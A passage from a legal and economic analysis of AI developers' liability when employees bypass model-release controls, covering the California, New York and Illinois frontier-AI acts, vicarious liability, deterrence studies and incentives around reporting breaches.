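None of the three acts answers this directly, so courts would have to interpret the wording, which favors the state. The duty to comply rests on the company, and the penalty applies when the company "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework," with no exception for a company that tried its best. Lawmakers knew how to write such an exception, because the same acts excuse a false statement about safety if it was reasonable and the company made it in good faith. The duty to comply would also require very little of the company if an engineer doing her job could skip a mandatory test without putting the company in breach.

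The company's best reply is that a framework consists of "technical and organizational protocols." It could argue that it complied by setting up sensible protocols and enforcing them, and that one evasion is not a failure of the whole system. This argument is stronger if the company's own controls caught the evasion quickly.

Much would depend on the framework's wording. If the company promises that it "will not release" a model of this kind until reviewers have approved it, an early launch breaks the promise no matter who was responsible. If the company states that it "maintains controls designed to prevent" unapproved releases, the state would have to show that the controls were poor.

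In California, the early launch probably puts the company in breach if its framework requires the missing review. A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, so the company may be in breach on that ground too if it planned to publish the report on launch day and the engineer released the model earlier. The skipped test is a breach if the framework requires that test. The published weights are harder to classify, because the company can argue that it did not make the model available to anyone and that its engineer stole it. But if the company promised in its framework that no one person can export weights, and she did so alone, the company has broken that promise regardless of her motive.

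The answer is probably the same in New York, with two differences. First, New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California asks only how the company "approaches" each one. More detailed promises are easier for one employee to break. Second, New York's act preserves the developer's right to argue that another person is responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a serious incident. A company that blames a rogue engineer might cite that provision, but it should not defeat a claim for a penalty, because it concerns responsibility for harm rather than whether the company followed its framework.

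Illinois also requires an auditor to report whether the company has "substantially complied" and to describe any material deviations. The report might not mention one engineer's minor shortcut. But the section on penalties does not contain the word "substantially," so the Attorney General could still seek a penalty for a breach that the auditor thought minor. Illinois passed its act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A federal law overriding such acts would end these duties, and California's act expressly gives way to such a law.

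The objection about weak rules is stronger here than in negligence. The acts list the subjects a framework must cover but mostly let the company decide how strict to be. A developer can replace an inconvenient promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Public criticism may discourage that, and New York's regulator can make rules requiring more disclosure. But a company that promises little can comply easily, and the penalties do not change this.

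### What the statutes add to a lawsuit

A $1 million penalty is 0.5% of the factory owners' loss. New York and Illinois expressly deny private claimants a right to sue for a violation, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. But all three acts preserve rights and remedies under other laws. A company cannot defend a negligence claim simply by showing that it followed its framework, and a claimant can try to use a breach of the framework as evidence.

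In California she may be able to do more. Under section 669 of the state's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute and caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. The factory owners would say that SB 53 exists to prevent cyberattacks with powerful models. The company would answer that the act is about disasters costing more than $1 billion, and that this attack had human oversight because criminals directed it. The company probably has the better argument. Even if the presumption applied, the company could rebut it by proving that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. Showing that it had good controls would help a lot, but showing only that the engineer disobeyed would not.

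Illinois's audits may help claimants more than any penalty would. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The company must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward. Suppose an auditor writes in 2028 that one person can still export the weights, and an engineer does so in 2029. The company could not plausibly claim it was unaware of the danger, and the owners' lawyers would know to request the full report.

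## Does the prospect of damages make a company enforce its release rules?

The prospect of damages probably makes a large developer somewhat stricter about releases, but less so than the size of the possible loss would suggest. The effect depends largely on how likely a court is to hold the company liable and how much the company earns by launching early. No known study has measured the effect at an AI developer. The best evidence comes from polluting factories and American hospitals, where researchers compared places where the law had changed with places where it had not.

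### Why economists would charge the employer

If the engineer in the factory example owned $200 million, it would matter little whether the law held her or the company liable. She would either take great care or demand higher pay for bearing the risk, and she and the company could divide the cost by contract. Lewis Kornhauser analyzed the choice between personal and company liability this way in 1982, and Alan Sykes developed the analysis in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984).

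The result changes when the employee is judgment-proof. An engineer with $1 million can lose at most $1 million, whether she wrecks machinery worth $2 million or $200 million. If only she were liable, the company could keep the revenue from a hasty launch while the factory owners bore most of the loss. Vicarious liability moves the loss to the company, which can pay it and also decides what she can access, how much she earns and whether she keeps her job.

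Making an employer pay damages prevents more accidents if the employer can see or influence how careful its staff are. A trucking company has limited control over a driver on the road. An AI developer has more control over its engineers because they release models through software that the company can program to record or block what they do.

But the company can do little more to the engineer than dismiss her and stop paying her, a limit that Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell examined in 1993. Suppose that a shortcut would let her meet the launch date and earn a $50,000 bonus, and that dismissal would cost her $1 million in pay and shares. The shortcut has one chance in 1,000 of causing the $200 million loss, so the expected harm is $200,000, four times her bonus. If the company dismisses only people whose shortcuts cause harm, her expected loss is $1,000, far less than the bonus, so she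 will take the shortcut.

To deter the employee, the company has to punish the evasion itself, and it must catch more than one evasion in 20. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, has argued that liability can make companies reluctant to look for wrongdoing by their employees. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that fining or imprisoning employees can be worthwhile because the penalties an employer can impose may be too weak.

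### How much of the loss reaches the engineer

An employer that has paid for an employee's wrong can sometimes sue the employee to recover the money. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a truck driver had backed into his father at work. The employer's insurer compensated the father, then recovered the money from the son by suing in the employer's name. The House of Lords allowed this by three votes to two, but the decision was so unpopular that British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded with the victim or acted willfully.

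California law often shifts the loss from the employee to the company. Section 2802 of its Labor Code requires an employer to cover what an employee necessarily spends or loses as a direct consequence of doing her job. This includes losses from obeying the company's orders, even unlawful ones, unless she believed at the time that they were unlawful. She cannot waive this protection. If the factory owners sue an engineer who carelessly skipped a test, the company will probably have to pay for her lawyers and any damages she owes.

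It is less clear whether the employee responsible for the early launch is entitled to indemnity. The company could argue that a loss she brought on herself by defying its rules was not a necessary part of her job. But California courts have borrowed the scope-of-employment test from vicarious liability to decide indemnity claims. If the launch was close enough to her job to make the company liable, it may also be close enough to entitle her to indemnity. An engineer who publishes the weights out of a grudge has a very weak claim to indemnity, but she cannot pay $200 million anyway.

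California also bars employers from deducting the cost of an ordinary mistake from an employee's wages. That leaves the company with dismissal, smaller future bonuses and the loss of unvested shares. These penalties can be powerful at an AI developer, where staff often hold valuable equity, as Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI. A developer that wants its engineers to take release rules seriously can therefore do more through its pay policy than by threatening to sue them.

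### When controls pay for themselves

Suppose a set of release controls, like the two-person rule in the earlier example, cuts the yearly chance of a $200 million loss from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. This prevents an expected loss of $3 million a year. If the controls cost $1 million a year, they are well worth having for society as a whole.

The company saves that $3 million only if it would have had to pay for the damage, so its expected saving is $3 million multiplied by the chance that a court holds it liable after an accident. The controls therefore pay for themselves only if that chance exceeds one third, or two thirds if they cost $2 million.

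The factory owners' chance of winning could be below one third, even with a $200 million loss and an obvious wrongdoer, because they have several things to prove. Say they have an 80 percent chance of tracing the attack to the developer's model, an 80 percent chance of then showing that the engineer was careless and acted within the scope of her employment, and a 50 percent chance of proving causation after that. Their overall chance is then 32 percent, so a company that cared only about damages would not buy the controls. A likely settlement has the same effect, since a company that expects to settle for a third of the loss would save only that third by preventing it.

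Direct liability gives the company a further reason to adopt good controls, because they give it a defense. Under vicarious liability, controls make an accident less likely but do not reduce what the company owes if one happens. Suppose the company faces only direct liability and the controls amount to reasonable care. Without the controls, it expects to pay $4 million a year (2 percent of $200 million) multiplied by the chance of losing in court, rather than nothing. The controls are worth buying if that chance exceeds one quarter.

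The company's own interests also matter, and they differ between the variants. Publication of the weights would badly hurt a company that sells access to a secret model. If a leak would cost the developer $500 million in lost business, cutting the annual chance of one by 1.5 percentage points saves it $7.5 million a year on average, so it would buy the controls even if no court ever held it liable. This makes it less worrying that vicarious liability for a leak out of spite is uncertain at best. An early launch, by contrast, brings in customers, and without liability the company might quietly welcome it. The threat of damages therefore matters most for early launches, where vicarious liability probably applies.

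### What the company gains by launching first

The $1 million price of the controls leaves out the cost of delay. If reviews also cost the developer $4 million a year in sales because some customers sign up with a competitor that launched sooner, the controls cost it $5 million. That is more than the $3 million it would save even if a court were certain to hold it liable. Most of those sales go to the competitor, so they are not a loss to society. A developer can therefore have good commercial reasons to reject controls that would benefit everyone else.

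Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, gives several reasons why leading AI developers may take too little care. They are in what he calls an "existential" race for market share. Safety research costs money up front, and much of the benefit goes to competitors. A serious accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the company that caused it would bear only part of that harm. He also expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. An optimistic founder may put the yearly chance of disaster at 0.1 percent when it is really 2 percent, and so see the controls as a waste of money.

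Even in a company that takes liability seriously, bonuses can weaken the incentive to enforce release rules. A head of product who earns a bonus for this year's launches may have left before a lawsuit ends, and shareholders bear the damages. A bonus that depends only on launching also rewards engineers who skip the required reviews. To encourage managers to weigh the risk, the board can make bonuses depend on passing the reviews or pay part of them several years later.

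A company pays no damages for harm that nobody can trace to it, and harm from published weights is especially hard to trace. A company may also pay less in damages if it keeps poor records of its internal deployments, unless a court shifts the burden of proof to it, as in *Haft*.

Even when the owners trace the attack, a jury may put some of the blame elsewhere. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in hypothetical accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping call made with a cloned voice. They could initially divide the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company deploying it and the AI system itself. About 36 percent gave the system some of the blame. After being told that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, participants moved that blame to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27 to 73 percent of cases, depending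 on the method of calculation.

None of the scenarios involved a disobedient employee, and reading a paragraph online is very different from sitting through a trial. Still, the shift could matter if the factory owners had neglected to update their software. In California, the company owes less for the machinery when blame shifts to the owners, but not when it shifts to the hackers. If jurors found the owners 20 percent at fault, the company would owe $160 million instead of $200 million.

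### Losses larger than the company

A small developer with $50 million in assets would save at most $750,000 a year (1.5 percent of $50 million) from the $1 million controls, so it will not buy them even if it is certain to be held liable. Shavell analyzed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

The largest developers could pay for the factories but perhaps not for a catastrophe. For example, a developer might have $20 billion in assets and a model that could cause $100 billion of damage. A control costing $30 million a year would cut the yearly chance of that damage from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. The table compares what the company can expect to pay, assuming courts always trace the harm to it and judge the case correctly.

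| | Without the control | With the control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance of disaster | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Expected damage to others | $200 million | $100 million |
| Expected payment under strict liability | $40 million | $20 million |
| Expected payment under negligence | $40 million | Nothing |

The control prevents $100 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth its $30 million cost. But under strict liability it saves the company only $20 million, so the company does not buy it. Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so the control saves it $40 million and is worth buying. Shavell showed that negligence can therefore keep a company careful at levels of wealth too low for strict liability to do so. If the company had only $10 billion, neither rule would lead it to buy the control.

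This supports Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence as the main basis of developers' liability. He also thinks negligence takes better account of benefits that a developer creates for others but cannot charge for. If a model helps researchers find new drugs, the developer may collect only a small part of the value. Making the developer pay for all the harm could lead it to hold back a model that is good for society overall.

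Weil prefers strict liability partly because he doubts that courts can make the calculation negligence requires. A court can ask whether the company skipped a known test, but it is much less able to decide whether the company should have spent another year on safety research or built the model at all. If nobody knows of a precaution that would have prevented the disaster, a careful company owes nothing under negligence and can ignore the remaining $100 million of expected damage. Under strict liability it would still expect to pay $20 million a year, so it would have a reason to look for better precautions or deploy fewer dangerous models. To deal with losses that no company could pay, Weil would add punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe and require developers to carry insurance.

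On release rules, Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument, because courts can establish facts such as whether two people approved a release or whether someone ran the required test. Weil's argument is better suited to a model that everyone approved without understanding it. Vicarious liability is strict for the company, so insolvency weakens its deterrent effect, as the table shows. A developer facing a possible catastrophe therefore has more reason to fear a claim about its own controls than one based on the engineer's mistake.

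### What insurance does to the incentive

Insurance can protect victims when a company would otherwise be unable to pay, but it also reduces what the company loses in an accident. If the developer's policy covers everything above the first $20 million, the $1 million controls save the company at most $300,000 a year. The company will buy them only if the insurer reduces the premium by at least $700,000. An insurer that could verify the controls could afford that reduction, because the controls would cut its expected payments by up to $2.7 million.

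Trout describes insurers that have audited their customers, enforced private safety codes and paid for safety research, but also insurers that underpriced risks to win business. Some encouraged customers to go through box-checking exercises or hide information to avoid liability. Insurance reduces risk overall only if the insurer's efforts lower it by more than the carelessness of insured customers raises it.

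Trout expects insurers to be most useful for catastrophic accidents that do not involve a company's own customers, because strangers, unlike customers, cannot punish a company for a bad product. Stolen weights and escaped research agents fit that description. He does not expect the market to produce suitable policies unaided, so he would require leading developers to insure against catastrophe, preferably through one specialized insurer that they might own jointly. He would not let a developer rely on its own insurance company. His reasoning on this point is sound, since moving money between two parts of the same group does not bring in an outsider with a reason to check the release system. Trout's employer could gain from mandatory insurance, although he says it did not fund the research.

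### When parent companies stopped paying for pollution

The closest real-world test concerns parent companies and their subsidiaries. A parent that must pay when its subsidiary cannot is much like an employer that must pay for harm an engineer causes. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent for cleaning up land that an insolvent subsidiary had polluted. Until then, some federal appeals courts had held parents liable merely for having the ability to control the subsidiary, while others used a narrower standard. The decision therefore reduced parents' liability mainly in the parts of the country where courts had used the broader standard.

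In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared plants in the two groups of regions before and after the decision, looking at plants that had the same parent company or used the same chemicals. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the decision, plants in the affected regions increased their toxic emissions to the ground by about 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment did not change noticeably, so higher production does not explain the increase in emissions.

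As the theory predicts, the increase came mainly from subsidiaries in weaker financial condition, whose parents had been most likely to end up paying, and from companies whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price. The link to executive pay supports the concern about bonuses, although launch bonuses at AI developers are a different kind of reward.

However, Akey and Appel found no change in efforts to reduce pollution through better operating practices, such as record keeping. Access controls that stop one person from exporting weights resemble modified equipment, but reviews and sign-offs are operating practices. The study therefore gives more reason to expect liability to affect the controls a developer builds into its systems than how closely its staff follow release procedures.

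### What doctors and hospitals did

There are many more studies of medical liability, but their results are less consistent. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared five states that capped patients' damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 states that did not. If liability makes hospitals careful, safety should have worsened in the five states.

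*The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) reports that a 2020 version of the study found a 16 percent rise in preventable harm to patients across 22 measures, such as injuries from hospital errors, while malpractice payments per physician fell by 31 percent. Needleman considers this the best available study because it is large and follows the same states over time. However, he was arguing for a higher cap in California, and other researchers read the evidence differently.

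*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, including an earlier version of Zabinski and Black's. Most found no link between the risk of liability and the quality of care. For example, 15 of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics found no evidence of a link. Needleman replies that many of these studies were too small to detect an effect, and that nearly all of their estimates pointed toward worse care when liability was reduced. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review that received funding from a hospital association, concluded that caps on damages reduced services and spending without generally harming patients.

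In 2015, Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed an early draft of Zabinski and Black's study for Jotwell, an online law journal, and explained why doctors might barely feel the threat of damages. Only about 2 percent of patients injured by negligence sue. Insurance normally pays those who win, and a doctor's premium rarely depends on the doctor's own record. Engstrom also pointed out that something else might have changed in the five states, and that hospital billing records miss many errors.

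Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) studied treatment for which doctors faced no liability. Active-duty members of the U.S. military cannot sue over negligent care in a military hospital but can in a civilian one, and their relatives can sue in both. The study compared these groups and also used base hospital closures, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue. Inpatient spending was about 5 percent lower when patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), an NBER summary of an earlier version, adds that patients who could not sue received 22 percent less diagnostic testing.

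Liability evidently changed what the doctors did, but the extra tests did not make patients measurably healthier. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive," and military doctors and patients are not typical. Liability can also reduce treatment. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, a companion study, found that doctors performed more cesarean sections when mothers could not sue, again without measurable harm. A developer worried about lawsuits might similarly add tests that look good to a jury but would not have caught the model's hacking ability.

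The standard the law sets for doctors may affect the quality of care more than the amount they could owe in damages. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found signs that treatment improved after states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards, but no evidence that it worsened after states capped damages. If the same is true of AI, a clear legal standard for releasing dangerous models could do more to make companies enforce their release rules than the prospect of larger damages.

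### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

The results are similarly uncertain in other areas. Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter?*, examined reviews of research on car accidents, medicine and several other fields. They found no conclusive evidence that liability does or does not deter harmful behavior, except for the liability of company directors to shareholders.

Some of the reasons for weak deterrence in medicine do not apply to the factory example. Owners who lose $200 million are far more likely to sue than an injured patient who may not know anyone made a mistake. The company would pay much of the award itself unless it had unusually generous insurance, and it can change its release software in a way that a hospital cannot change a surgeon's judgment. In these respects a large developer is more like the parent companies in Akey and Appel's study, and it would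 probably spend more on controls if it expected to pay damages.

The size of the effect on AI developers is harder to predict. The pollution study concerned costs that companies knew well, since a federal cleanup cost $43 million on average. A developer has no similar record of claims to estimate its liability from. Its managers may ignore a risk they have never seen, or overreact after the first large award.

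Researchers would also have trouble detecting the effect. There is no public count of unsanctioned deployments, so outsiders would have no way to tell even if liability cut them in half. Liability's effects on pollution and medical care are easier to study, because American plants report their toxic emissions to the government in pounds and hospitals' billing records cover millions of patients.

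## Does liability discourage people from reporting breaches?

Liability gives a company a reason not to learn about its employees' breaches, and often a stronger reason not to tell outsiders about them. Nobody has measured how often companies act on those reasons. Studies of employee hotlines and hospitals suggest that internal reports do not usually lead to more lawsuits, and that admitting a mistake can cost less than hiding it when the victim already knows of the harm. Researchers know much less about whether an employer's liability discourages its staff from reporting breaches.

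### Why a company might prefer not to know

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) argues that holding companies liable for their employees' crimes can make them less willing to look for those crimes. *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Arlen, 2012) restates the argument and says that companies need similar incentives under civil liability.

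The argument depends on the difference between preventing breaches and detecting them. Software that requires two people to approve a release makes a breach harder to commit, so it can only reduce what the company owes. Monitoring staff, investigating suspicions and reporting wrongdoing also deter breaches, because employees know they may be caught, but these measures expose the breaches that still happen. A company that is liable for its employees' wrongs, however hard it tried to prevent them, may then have to pay for more of them.

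Suppose an AI developer's staff breach its release procedure ten times a year. Outsiders learn of 10 percent of the breaches, and each one they discover costs the company $10 million in damages and penalties. The company is considering a confidential reporting system. Fewer people would take shortcuts if a colleague might report them, so breaches would fall to six a year. But every report would create a record and start an inquiry, so outsiders would learn of 40 percent of the remaining breaches.

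| | Without the system | With the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaches a year | 10 | 6 |
| Share that outsiders learn of | 10% | 40% |
| Average number that outsiders learn of | 1 | 2.4 |
| Expected cost to the company | $10 million | $24 million |

If every breach does equal harm, the system reduces harm by 40 percent but more than doubles the company's expected payments. It would save the company money only if outsiders learned of fewer than one in six of the remaining breaches. A company that cared only about these payments would refuse the system even if it were free.

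If outsiders found out about every breach anyway, ten breaches would cost $100 million and six would cost $60 million, so the system would easily pay for itself. Arlen accepts that a company's own investigations matter less when the wrong is obvious, such as a massive oil spill. The attack on the factories is only partly obvious, because the owners will notice $200 million of wrecked machinery but may not find out whose model the criminals used. Only insiders know about a skipped test on a model that never hurts anyone, but nobody can claim damages for it, so the company risks at most a statutory penalty. Companies have the strongest incentive not to look for breaches that cause harm the victims cannot trace, such as a leak of model weights.

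The example also assumes that reports never arrive in time to prevent harm. If they let the company stop four of the six remaining breaches in time, only two would cause harm. If outsiders learned of 40 percent of those, the company's expected cost would be $8 million, less than it pays without the system. So the speed of reports matters as much as secrecy. A colleague's message on the first morning of the early launch could save the company the entire $200 million, but a report can't undo a leak of the weights.

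Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, argues that corporate criminal liability can give a company a stronger reason to monitor its employees, report their crimes and turn in those responsible. He disagrees with economists who think harsh penalties make companies monitor less. Yet he accepts that companies rarely report themselves despite legal incentives to do so, and he blames fines that companies can absorb as a cost of doing business and reduced sentences for companies whose compliance programs failed.

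Arlen thinks companies don't report breaches because reporting exposes them to too much extra liability, while Coffee thinks the penalties are too small to change their behavior. These explanations conflict for any one company, since a fine too small to worry about gives it little reason to hide a breach. But Coffee also observes that the loss of reputation often exceeds the fine, which could keep a company quiet regardless of its legal liability. He warns that nobody knows how many corporate violations go undetected, so either explanation is hard to test.

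These arguments mostly treat the company as a single decision-maker. In practice, an employee has to tell a manager, and the company then has to investigate, keep a record and decide whether to tell outsiders. Different people make these decisions, and they fear different consequences.

### Telling a manager

The engineer who broke the rule has the most to lose by reporting it. In the earlier example, dismissal would cost her $1 million in pay and shares. If the company dismisses everyone it knows has broken the rule, but catches only one evasion in 20, her expected loss is $50,000 if she keeps quiet and $1 million if she confesses. Strict punishment may therefore deter both shortcuts and confessions. A company that expects to pay damages has more reason to punish evasions, so its liability can discourage confessions even if the engineer never thinks about a lawsuit.

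A colleague who noticed the skipped test has broken no rule, but she may still worry that reporting it would put her job at risk. Her report might also lose her team a launch bonus. If she owns shares in the company, a large award against it would reduce her wealth.

Neither woman has as much reason as a doctor to fear being sued. Claimants often sue doctors personally, whereas the factory owners would sue the company because it has the money. California also requires employers to cover most losses that employees incur through ordinary mistakes at work. Holding the employer liable could therefore make it easier for an employee to report a breach, as long as she trusts her employer not to fire her for it.

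The nearest evidence comes from health care, where researchers have often asked staff why they do not report errors. Aljabari and Kadhim (2021), in *Common Barriers to Reporting Medical Errors*, reviewed 30 studies, most based on questionnaires. Fear of consequences was the most common barrier, appearing in 63 percent of the studies, while lack of feedback appeared in 27 percent. But "consequences" could mean a lawsuit, a reprimand or an awkward conversation, so the 63 percent figure does not isolate the effect of liability.

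A larger review, *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, counted these fears separately. It found 161 mentions of adverse consequences as a barrier to reporting across 110 articles. Of these, 30 concerned litigation, 24 blame, 22 other people's judgment and 10 harm to a career, while 51 were too general to classify. These are counts of how often researchers mentioned each fear, so they don't measure how many reports it prevented.

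Staff who are asked about each fear separately tend to have several. In *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, a survey of 211 people who worked in cancer care, 59 percent said they worried about legal action, about 49 percent about disciplinary action, and 48 percent about unfair blame. Sixty-one percent agreed with the vaguer statement that they did not want to get into trouble, which could cover all three. Someone who worries about a lawsuit may still report the error.

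*Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals* reports a survey of 291 health professionals at an Ethiopian hospital. After adjustment for other factors, those who feared a legal penalty had about 70 percent lower odds of saying they often reported incidents. This estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 87 percent. In the same analysis, a lack of feedback was also a significant factor, with an estimated effect about as large as that of legal fear, but fear of blame was not significant.

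This is some evidence that fear of legal consequences matters separately from blame, but other studies distinguish the two less clearly. *Critical Incident Disclosing Behaviors and Associated Factors among Nurses*, a survey of 288 nurses in the same region of Ethiopia, found that both administrative sanctions and legal penalties discouraged reporting. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on nurses, lists discipline, demotion, job loss, legal action and blame from coworkers together.

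All of this evidence is weak on employer liability for more basic reasons. The staff described their own fears and often their own reporting, and people who report little may overstate the obstacles. A nurse who fears a "legal penalty" may be thinking of prosecution or the loss of her license, not damages that her hospital would pay. None of these surveys compared staff whose employers faced different liability rules. A much better study would follow Frakes and Gruber, who compared military patients who could sue with those who could not, but would count incident reports instead of medical tests.

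The surveys suggest that, without any change in the law, an AI developer could encourage reporting by telling people what happened after they reported a problem. An engineer who hears that her last warning led to a fix has a reason to send another, even if she is nervous about it.

### Investigating and keeping records

After an employee reports a breach, managers and lawyers must decide how thoroughly to investigate and what to write down. Their main legal worry is that claimants will obtain these records. A single message may help prove that the company was negligent, that it adopted the release as its own, or that it owes punitive damages.

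Ramakrishnan's argument that testing produces evidence for claimants therefore also applies to internal investigations. He notes that market pressure already discourages companies from finding bad news about their own products, and the prospect of lawsuits discourages them further. Makers of cars, chemicals and many consumer products have regulators who can demand tests or disclosures. He thinks a self-interested AI developer has less reason to look for risks because it faces no comparable regulator. The new state acts only partly make up for the lack of one, since they concentrate on catastrophic risks and leave much of the detail to the companies.

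Wendy Wagner made a similar argument about toxic chemicals in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). A person who falls ill after exposure to a chemical must normally prove that it can cause her disease. The studies that could prove this are slow and expensive, and the manufacturer is usually in the best position to carry them out. If it does none, she may have no case, so the manufacturer can benefit from staying ignorant.

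The skipped test could put an AI developer in the same position. Suppose managers learn of the omission only after criminals attack the factories. If they run the test now and it shows that the model can hack, the owners will have good evidence that running it on time would have made a difference. If nobody runs it, the owners must persuade a court to infer this. A lawyer who thought only about the pending claim might advise against the test, even though the result could help the company prevent another attack.

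The same incentive can affect how a company releases a model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing whether to publish a model's weights or keep the model on its own servers. Published weights leave no logs of use, so the requirement to prove causation gives the developer a reason to choose the more dangerous release. Under negligence, the developer must weigh this advantage against the risk that a jury will find the open release careless.

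Ramakrishnan concludes that strict liability would at best partly solve the problem, and might do more harm than the problem itself. The claimant would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence that the model caused the harm would become even more valuable to her. Evidence of bad behavior would still matter too, because it can increase awards for pain and suffering and justify punitive damages.

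Companies also have good reasons to keep records. A developer accused of careless supervision can use its logs to show who approved a release, what the tests found and how quickly it reacted to a warning. Without logs, it must rely on the jury believing its employees' memories. If the company's failings left a gap in the evidence, a court may also require it to prove that it did not cause the harm, as in *Haft*.

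This defense works better when the engineer publishes weights out of a grudge than in the early launch. In the grudge case, the main claim is likely to be that the company guarded the weights carelessly, and proof of care directly rebuts it. In the early launch, the company is probably vicariously liable even if its controls were excellent. Good records might then spare it punitive damages, but they would not defeat the claim for $200 million. Arlen's concern is therefore most serious for the early launch, which is also the breach companies are most tempted to tolerate.

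A company that conceals a breach also takes legal risks. California allows punitive damages for fraud, which includes intentionally concealing an important fact in order to injure someone or deprive them of property or legal rights. Courts can also penalize a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit. These rules discourage a company from hiding a report it has already received. They do much less to encourage it to set up a reporting system or order a test, because a company that hasn't looked for breaches has no findings to conceal.

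How a company responds to a reported problem may matter more than whether it put the problem in writing. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages after a Ford Pinto caught fire in a rear-end collision. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel system was weak, and the company had sold the car without inexpensive fixes. The test results were damaging mainly because Ford had them and did so little in response. If a developer takes a model offline within an hour of receiving a report, the record of that report would help its case before a jury.

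Lawyers can keep some of an investigation confidential. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can protect what employees tell a company's lawyers to help the company get legal advice. The underlying facts are not protected, so claimants can still ask an engineer under oath whether she skipped a test. Privilege makes it safer to investigate, but if only the lawyers see the findings, the people who maintain the release system may never learn what went wrong.

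Companies may also restrict what employees know because they fear outside reports. Collier, in *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, describes a paper by Zheng in *The Accounting Review* about rewards for people who report their employers to the authorities. Zheng found that rewards that are too high make whistleblowing less likely, because employees no longer receive the information they need to report a problem. An AI developer with the same fear could limit test results to a few people, and the colleague in the factory example would then never notice the missing test.

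### Do internal reports lead to lawsuits?

The best data on this come from company hotlines. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzes nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American public companies, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest supplier of such systems. The paper recognizes that managers might fear a hotline as a "digital paper trail" that claimants could subpoena. If that fear were generally justified, companies with more reports should have faced more lawsuits later, or at least no fewer.

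Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of the study, compares companies whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically vary. The heavier users had 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 percent less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9 percent fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4 percent less.

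In the earlier version, Stubben and Welch also looked for a link between heavy hotline use and reports to outside regulators, and found none. This result matters for Arlen's argument because the reporting system in the worked example costs the company more than it saves only if it raises the share of breaches that outsiders learn of from 10 percent to more than about 17 percent. Stubben and Welch did not measure that share, but their result gives no sign of such an increase. They think managers use reports to deal with problems before lawsuits arise.

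However, well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Stubben and Welch found that companies that used their reporting systems heavily were older and more profitable, and that companies with weaker corporate governance used theirs less. They controlled for related differences, but they did not assign hotlines to companies at random. They also could not read employees' reports, so they could not tell whether a particular complaint prevented a lawsuit or helped someone win one.

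Most of the reports had little in common with an unapproved model release. About 55 percent concerned personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment, and 8 percent concerned workplace safety. A manager who learns of harassment early can often stop it before the employee sues. The results therefore apply better to the early launch, which a quick report could also stop, than to published weights.

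The study also measured whether reports led to legal trouble, so it doesn't show whether fear of legal trouble reduced reporting. Executives may discourage reports even if the reports would help them. According to an article about the research on the website of NAVEX, which sells hotlines, many executive teams had a stated "goal" of zero reports. A company can reach that goal by keeping employees unaware of the hotline or uncomfortable using it.

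### Telling outsiders

After investigating, the company must decide whether to tell the authorities, the victims or the public. Its executives may fear damages, penalties and bad publicity, and sometimes prosecution. Arlen gives the example of a company that finds a crime the government has only a 20 percent chance of discovering and punishing. If the penalty is $10 million, staying silent has an expected cost of $2 million, while reporting the crime costs the full $10 million unless the authorities reduce the penalty.

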